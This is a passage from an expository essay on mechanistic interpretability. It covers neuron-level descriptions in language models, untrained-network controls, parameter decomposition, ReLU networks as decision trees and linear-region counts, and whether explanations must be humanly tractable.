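In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced 257 neurons and picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, in six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name other states' capitals. Scaling five of the six groups up or down changed the top answer in ways that fit their labels. This is weaker evidence than the verb task because the researchers selected the neurons by hand and were free to choose the scaling. However, they also tested one of the neurons on 50 such questions, and scaling it could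 switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

In Shone and Dunlap's tests, neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

### A smaller share but a larger number

The 2.9% result comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) used the same 2.9% as a limit and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to stay within it. In all four families of dense models, which have no router, the share of neurons needed fell as models grew. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose about twentyfold.

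| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

This undercuts the use of a falling share as evidence that larger models are simpler. It doesn't contradict the claim that single neurons have describable functions, which the study didn't test.

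The study also qualifies the original figure, which excludes one expert that is active for every token. Tigges and colleagues left that expert untouched. When it is counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, although ranking all the neurons together would lower this to 12%.

Part of the neurons' apparent selectivity may come from the router. If an expert receives only certain tokens, its neurons can respond only to those tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This result may not hold for the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where routing depends much less on the token's identity.

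The text used to test a neuron's description also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) proposes testing descriptions on gibberish and on new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and checking whether a description predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The label "Colorado" passes easily on articles about Colorado, where it adds little to what any reader could guess.

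### Would an untrained network do as well?

Some of these results would look much the same in an untrained network. An untrained language model predicts at about chance, so deleting 92% of its neurons would hardly change its loss and would easily stay within the 2.9% limit.

A network's architecture can also concentrate its activations. In a simplified version of the neurons in these models, each activation is ReLU(g) × u, where g and u are independent draws from a bell curve. The strongest 7.8% of such activations already carry about 80% of the total squared activation, compared with 38% for numbers drawn directly from a bell curve. The informative part of Tigges and colleagues' result is therefore that 320 neurons per layer preserve good predictions, which no untrained model makes.

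They also compare neurons with random directions. That is the right control for testing whether neurons are special within a trained network, but it can't show whether training or the network's design makes them so. In an untrained ReLU network, about half the neurons are off on any input, while a random direction almost never gives exactly zero. Some of the hundredfold gap between activations and outputs in Arora and colleagues' circuits may likewise come from the nonlinear function itself.

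The 95% accuracy most needs a comparison with an untrained network. Autoencoder features from Heap and colleagues' random networks scored well on a similar test, and some untrained neurons might too. The 1% rate of unrelated contributions has a different weakness. A neuron that adds nothing readable doesn't add two unrelated concepts either, so an untrained network could have a rate near zero. But an untrained network should lack neurons like the one for "John", whose output has a recognizable meaning that fits the context.

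Repairing 73% of the damage would be harder in an untrained model, because switching off one of its neurons leaves almost no damage to repair. The verb circuits and the Texas experiment also involve abilities that only a trained model has.

### Splitting up the weights

A network's weights, unlike its activations, stay the same from one input to the next. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) calls them the most natural parts for a description that holds in every context. But reading weights one by one can mislead, even when the features they connect are perfectly interpretable. Many features share a limited number of dimensions, so two features that never occur together can still have a large weight between them. That weight looks like a connection, but the model either never uses it or performs slightly worse because of it.

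Parameter decomposition looks for larger pieces of the weights. It treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and writes that list as a sum of components. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, give three conditions:

- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the original weights.
- **Minimality:** the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
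- **Simplicity:** each component involves as few weight matrices, and as few independent directions within them, as possible.

Faithfulness alone is easy to satisfy, because we can take any random list of the right length as one component and whatever is left over as the other.

A small example shows how minimality helps. Suppose a weight matrix copies two numbers (x, y) unchanged, and only one of them is non-zero at a time. One split has a component that copies x and another that copies y. A second split has a component that outputs (x + y)/2 × (1, 1) and another that outputs (x − y)/2 × (1, −1). Both splits are exact, and their components are equally simple. On the input (2, 0), the first split needs only the component for x, while the second needs both of its components, since (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0).

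The original method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, made each component as large as the whole network, so it took a lot of computing resources. It used gradients to estimate which components were needed for an input, and kept a fixed number of them. It found the right components only for a very narrow range of settings.

The stochastic version of Bushnaq and colleagues works with smaller pieces:

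1. Write each weight matrix as W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …. When applied to an input x, each piece computes the single number v · x and adds that multiple of u to the output.
2. For every input, a small extra network predicts how important each piece is, as a number g between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply each piece by a random number between g and 1. A piece with g = 1 stays intact, while one with g = 0 can shrink by any amount.
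4. Train the pieces and the predictors so that the altered network still gives the original output, and the pieces still add up to the original weights.
5. Penalize large values of g.

Without the penalty, the predictors could set every g to 1, so nothing would shrink and any split of the weights would pass.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested this method on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. It recovered the mechanisms in all the networks used to test the older method, including one with superposition, meaning that it stores more features than it has neurons. It also succeeded on two harder networks that the older method could hardly handle, one with an extra matrix that copies its input and one with more layers. Single neurons are the wrong parts for a network with superposition, so fitted parts can be better there, but Cammarata claims that real networks mostly aren't built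 that way.

The method finds pieces within single matrices, and someone then has to group the pieces that belong to one mechanism. Grouping was easier in these tests than it would be in practice, because Bushnaq and colleagues already knew the right groups for the toy networks.

A random network can meet all three conditions if its inputs are sparse. For example, suppose a random matrix has 1,000 inputs, only three of which are non-zero at a time. Splitting the matrix into its 1,000 columns is exact, each column is as simple as a component can be, and 997 of them have no effect on any given input. This sparsity comes entirely from the data. To learn something about training, we would have to show that a trained network needs fewer pieces than a random one on the same inputs, or that its pieces predict behaviour that a random network doesn't have.

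Two successors from 2026 move towards realistic models. One of them, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applies parameter decomposition to language models and compares its method to singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into pieces of the form uvᵀ. Every matrix has a singular value decomposition, even a random one. The paper's method can use more pieces than a singular value decomposition does, and it chooses them by their effects on later layers.

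*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) interprets v as what a piece reads from the activations and u as what it writes, and lets the importance g depend on the whole sequence of tokens. In the toy networks, each predictor received only the number v · x for its own piece. Bushnaq and colleagues expected larger models to need more flexible predictors, but these carry the same risk as a complicated alignment map, because a predictor given the entire text could do part of the model's computation by choosing which pieces to switch on. Random shrinking limits this, because the output has to stay right even when the rejected pieces are partly present. One could test directly whether the predictors do this by freezing the pieces at a random split that still adds up to the weights, training only the predictors, and counting how many pieces each input then needs.

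## Must a person be able to follow the decomposition?

Someone could know what every neuron in a network does and still not understand the network, because there are too many neurons to keep track of. Human-tractability, the last condition listed in the first section, is easiest to examine in a decomposition whose parts are all simple. Every ReLU network has such a decomposition, since it computes a linear formula on each of many regions of its input space.

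### From network to decision tree

A ReLU is linear on either side of its kink, so once we know which neurons are on, the whole network reduces to one linear formula. Take the two-neuron network for |x| and feed its output, minus 1, into a third ReLU. The result, ReLU(|x| − 1), is also a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no tests that leads to a formula:

1. Test whether x > 0. This settles which of the first two neurons is on.
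2. If x > 0, the third neuron receives x − 1, so test whether x > 1. The output is x − 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't.
3. Otherwise, the third neuron receives −x − 1, so test whether x < −1. The output is −x − 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't.

In *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, Aytekin (2022) showed that every network with piecewise linear activation functions equals a tree of this kind, and concluded that neural networks are "interpretable by design". *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) gives a formal proof for feedforward ReLU networks. But Aytekin's conclusion doesn't follow from the equivalence, because a network with random weights also has an exact tree, with tests that are just as easy to read.

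A small tree can still be useful. For a network trained to compute y = x², Aytekin found a tree with 16 leaves (the formulas at the ends of the branches) and pruned it to five. A person can draw the five straight pieces and see where they depart from the parabola. Larger networks can produce trees too large to follow this way, since 64 units in the first layer already give at least 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 18 billion billion.

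### Counting the regions

Most of those branches are impossible when the network has few input variables, because no input passes all the tests along any one of them. For one hidden layer, we can count the possible branches.

With two inputs, each neuron switches on or off along a line in the plane. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) counts the regions these lines form by adding one line at a time. If no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point, the k-th line crosses the k − 1 earlier ones at different points, which cut it into k pieces. Each piece splits one region in two, so the k-th line adds k regions. The plane starts as one region, so n lines give 1 + (1 + 2 + … + n) regions, or 137 for 16 neurons.

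With d inputs, each line becomes a hyperplane, a flat surface with d − 1 dimensions. The earlier hyperplanes cut the new one into pieces, and each piece again splits one region in two. If R(n, d) is the number of regions, then

R(n, d) = R(n−1, d) + R(n−1, d−1).

Starting from one region when there are no neurons, this gives

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d).

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) credits this result to Zaslavsky. It is a maximum, and the network reaches it exactly when its hyperplanes are in general position, which is the condition on the lines extended to higher dimensions. Random weights almost surely meet this condition. Special weights can give fewer regions, and *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that counting them is then #P-hard, even with one hidden layer. Counting them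 is therefore at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check.

For 1,000 neurons and ten inputs, the formula gives about 2.66 × 10²³ regions. A person reading one region per second would need more than 8 million billion years to read them all. The network has about 12,000 parameters, so the list of regions is a far longer description of the same function.

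Gaines and Bi counted the regions of trained networks in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026). Every network with two inputs and one layer of 16 neurons had 137 regions. An untrained network would almost surely have 137 too, so this count is not evidence of what the network learned. Networks with five inputs and four layers of 16 neurons averaged about 5 million regions. For a network that predicts California house prices from eight inputs, with one layer of 128 neurons, Gaines and Bi stopped counting after 8 million. The formula gives about 1.5 trillion, so they had covered roughly five regions per million.

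A single region is much more manageable. Gaines and Bi prove that, for almost all weights, the regions of a fully connected ReLU network with d inputs have at most 2d faces on average, however many neurons and layers the network has. With ten inputs, a person would have to follow at most 20 inequalities for the average region, plus a linear formula with 11 numbers. Regions that contained training data tended to have more than 2d faces. For images of 784 pixels, the limit on the average rises to 1,568 inequalities, each with up to 784 weights.

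### Explanations built from regions

Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, use single regions to answer questions about a decision. Suppose that the network for ReLU(|x| − 1) sounds an alarm when its output is positive, and the input is x = 3. Their method answers "Why the alarm?" as follows:

1. Run the network and record which neurons are on.
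2. Write down the inequalities that keep each neuron in its present state, and those that make the alarm the chosen output. Here they are x > 0 (which fixes both first-layer neurons) and x > 1 (which fixes the third neuron and the alarm).
3. Remove every inequality that the others imply. Only x > 1 remains.

To answer "Why not silence?", the method looks for a nearby region where the network would stay silent by switching one neuron, then two, and so on. Here it switches off the third neuron and finds the region between 0 and 1. The answer is the inequality that separates the two regions, which is x > 1 again.

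These answers are exact, but the search may have to check up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns for n neurons. It also measures distance by the number of neurons switched, so the region it finds may not be the one reachable with the smallest change to the input. Woods and colleagues designed the method for control systems with few inputs. They concede that the explanations are arguably not very satisfying because of the number and complexity of the inequalities, and they report no experiments or tests with users. One could list a region's corners instead of its inequalities, but even a ten-dimensional box has 1,024 corners.

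In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) make the tree smaller by building only the branches that training examples reach. Extrapolating from smaller networks, they estimate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden neurons would take 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. Even so, they write that the trees' interpretability "remains theoretical in nature" without further simplification.

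They simplify by reporting each input's coefficient in the local formula, along with the coefficient multiplied by the input's value. This product is gradient times input again. The coefficients are exact within the region, but they don't predict the effect of a change large enough to move the input outside it.

### Reading, simulating and using

People who call a decomposition tractable may mean that a person can read each part. They may also mean that a person can work through the whole decomposition by hand in a reasonable time, which Zachary Lipton called simulatability, or that a person can use it for a stated task, such as finding the conditions under which a ship's controller turns the wrong way.

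The list of regions has readable parts, but nobody could work through the whole list. A person could run the network on one input by hand. With 1,000 neurons and ten input variables, this would take about 11,000 multiplications, or some 30 hours at ten seconds each. They would then have the right output but probably no better idea of why it was right. Lipton pointed out that a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

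A person can use an account without simulating it by hand. Astronomers use computers to calculate planetary orbits in detail, but they understand Newton's theory well enough to know which calculation to set up.

Whether an account is usable depends on the task. One region of the house-price network is enough to calculate how much a small change in one input would alter the predicted price of one house. But one region helps little in describing how the network treats houses near the coast, which may involve millions of regions. A rough summary that is right 95% of the time would be more useful for that than an exact list of all those regions.

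### An account that only a machine can check

Suppose a network recommends drug doses, and someone finds a 10-kilobyte program that reproduces its activations at every layer and correctly predicts the effect of any change to them. A computer has verified all this with a proof of 100 million steps. But the program's variables don't correspond to any concept people have. The program meets the first section's definition of "explanatory" because it distinguishes this network from others and supports correct predictions. Is it an explanation if no person can follow it?

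In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hold that trained networks contain explanations that researchers can extract. They call an account explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate results match the network's activations at each layer, so matching the outputs alone isn't enough. The dosing program is perfectly faithful by this definition. It also seems to meet their criteria for a mechanistic explanation, which must concern the network itself, refer to real entities, trace causes step by step, and be falsifiable.

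Faithfulness alone, though, is too easy to achieve, because a copy of the network matches every activation and the full decision tree determines them all. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore add that an explanation should compress what it explains in a way that helps people understand it. A zip file, for example, is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand. They also hold that the best explanation depends on the reader's concepts and purposes. The dosing program does not meet these further standards.

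Ayonrinde and Jaburi bridge the gap with a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important about the behaviour of a sufficiently comparable intelligence, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. In its weak form, they can understand most of the important behaviour. If the conjecture is true, someone should eventually be able to translate the program's variables into terms people can learn. Otherwise, networks may rely on what the two call alien concepts, which people could not understand however well they were explained. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for the conjecture and don't define its key term, the class of comparable intelligences, but they think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if at least the weak form is true.

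On another view, explanation is objective, so human limits are irrelevant. The Moon's pull explained the tides before anyone understood it, and people's ability to follow an argument varies with their training and notation. On this view, the dosing program is a complete explanation even though we cannot follow it. Williams and colleagues find a related assumption in the field's talk of "ground truth" features, which suggests that a network has one correct set of parts regardless of what anyone wants to know about it.

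This position is difficult to defend because researchers already have a complete and objective account of every network, namely its weights. If an explanation only had to be true and complete, there would be nothing left to explain. A defender can reply that an explanation must also be short, and that description length doesn't depend on human abilities. This requirement would exclude the list of regions but still admit the dosing program. The view is consistent, but it means that people may have no use for an explanation.

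Williams and colleagues apply their pluralist view to feature splitting, in which one sparse autoencoder finds a single feature and another, trained with different settings, finds several narrower ones. This is a problem if only one list of features is correct. If more than one can be correct, the coarse and fine features may suit different purposes. By Williams and colleagues' criteria, the dosing program would do well on prediction and intervention, since a computer can run it. Whether it meets their other criterion, causal understanding, depends on whether a computer can be the one that understands.

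The pluralist approach seems the most useful here, because under it we have to name the task. If engineers want to know whether any input leads to a dose above the legal limit, a computer can search the program for such an input, and nobody needs to understand the program's variables. But if a hospital wants to know whether the network relies on patients' symptoms or on their billing codes, someone has to connect the program's variables to symptoms and codes. So human-tractability is necessary when people have to judge the network's reasons, but not for every use of a decomposition.

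### When AI systems write and read the explanations

In some of the previous section's tests of neuron descriptions, AI systems wrote the descriptions and other models used them to make predictions. A high score on such a test shows that a model can use the description, but a person might misread it. A predicting model similar to the one that wrote the description might also share that model's mistakes, so tests with human readers would still be worth running.

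Plain-English descriptions also don't make the whole network practical to follow. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for a single token, and reading their descriptions at ten seconds each would take 33 days without a break.

An AI system could read them all and answer questions about the network. It might then be one of the tools that Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest could help people understand far more. The reader would have to trust its summary, but could test it. If the system reports that billing codes don't affect the dose, the hospital can change the codes and run the network again.

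A computer can likewise check the steps of a compact proof, so people don't have to read most of it, but they still have to understand the statement it proves. A doctor can use the statement "No input in this range leads to a dose above 50 milligrams" even if its proof has 100 million steps. If the statement were about variables that mean nothing to anyone, the doctor couldn't tell whether it was the guarantee the hospital needed.
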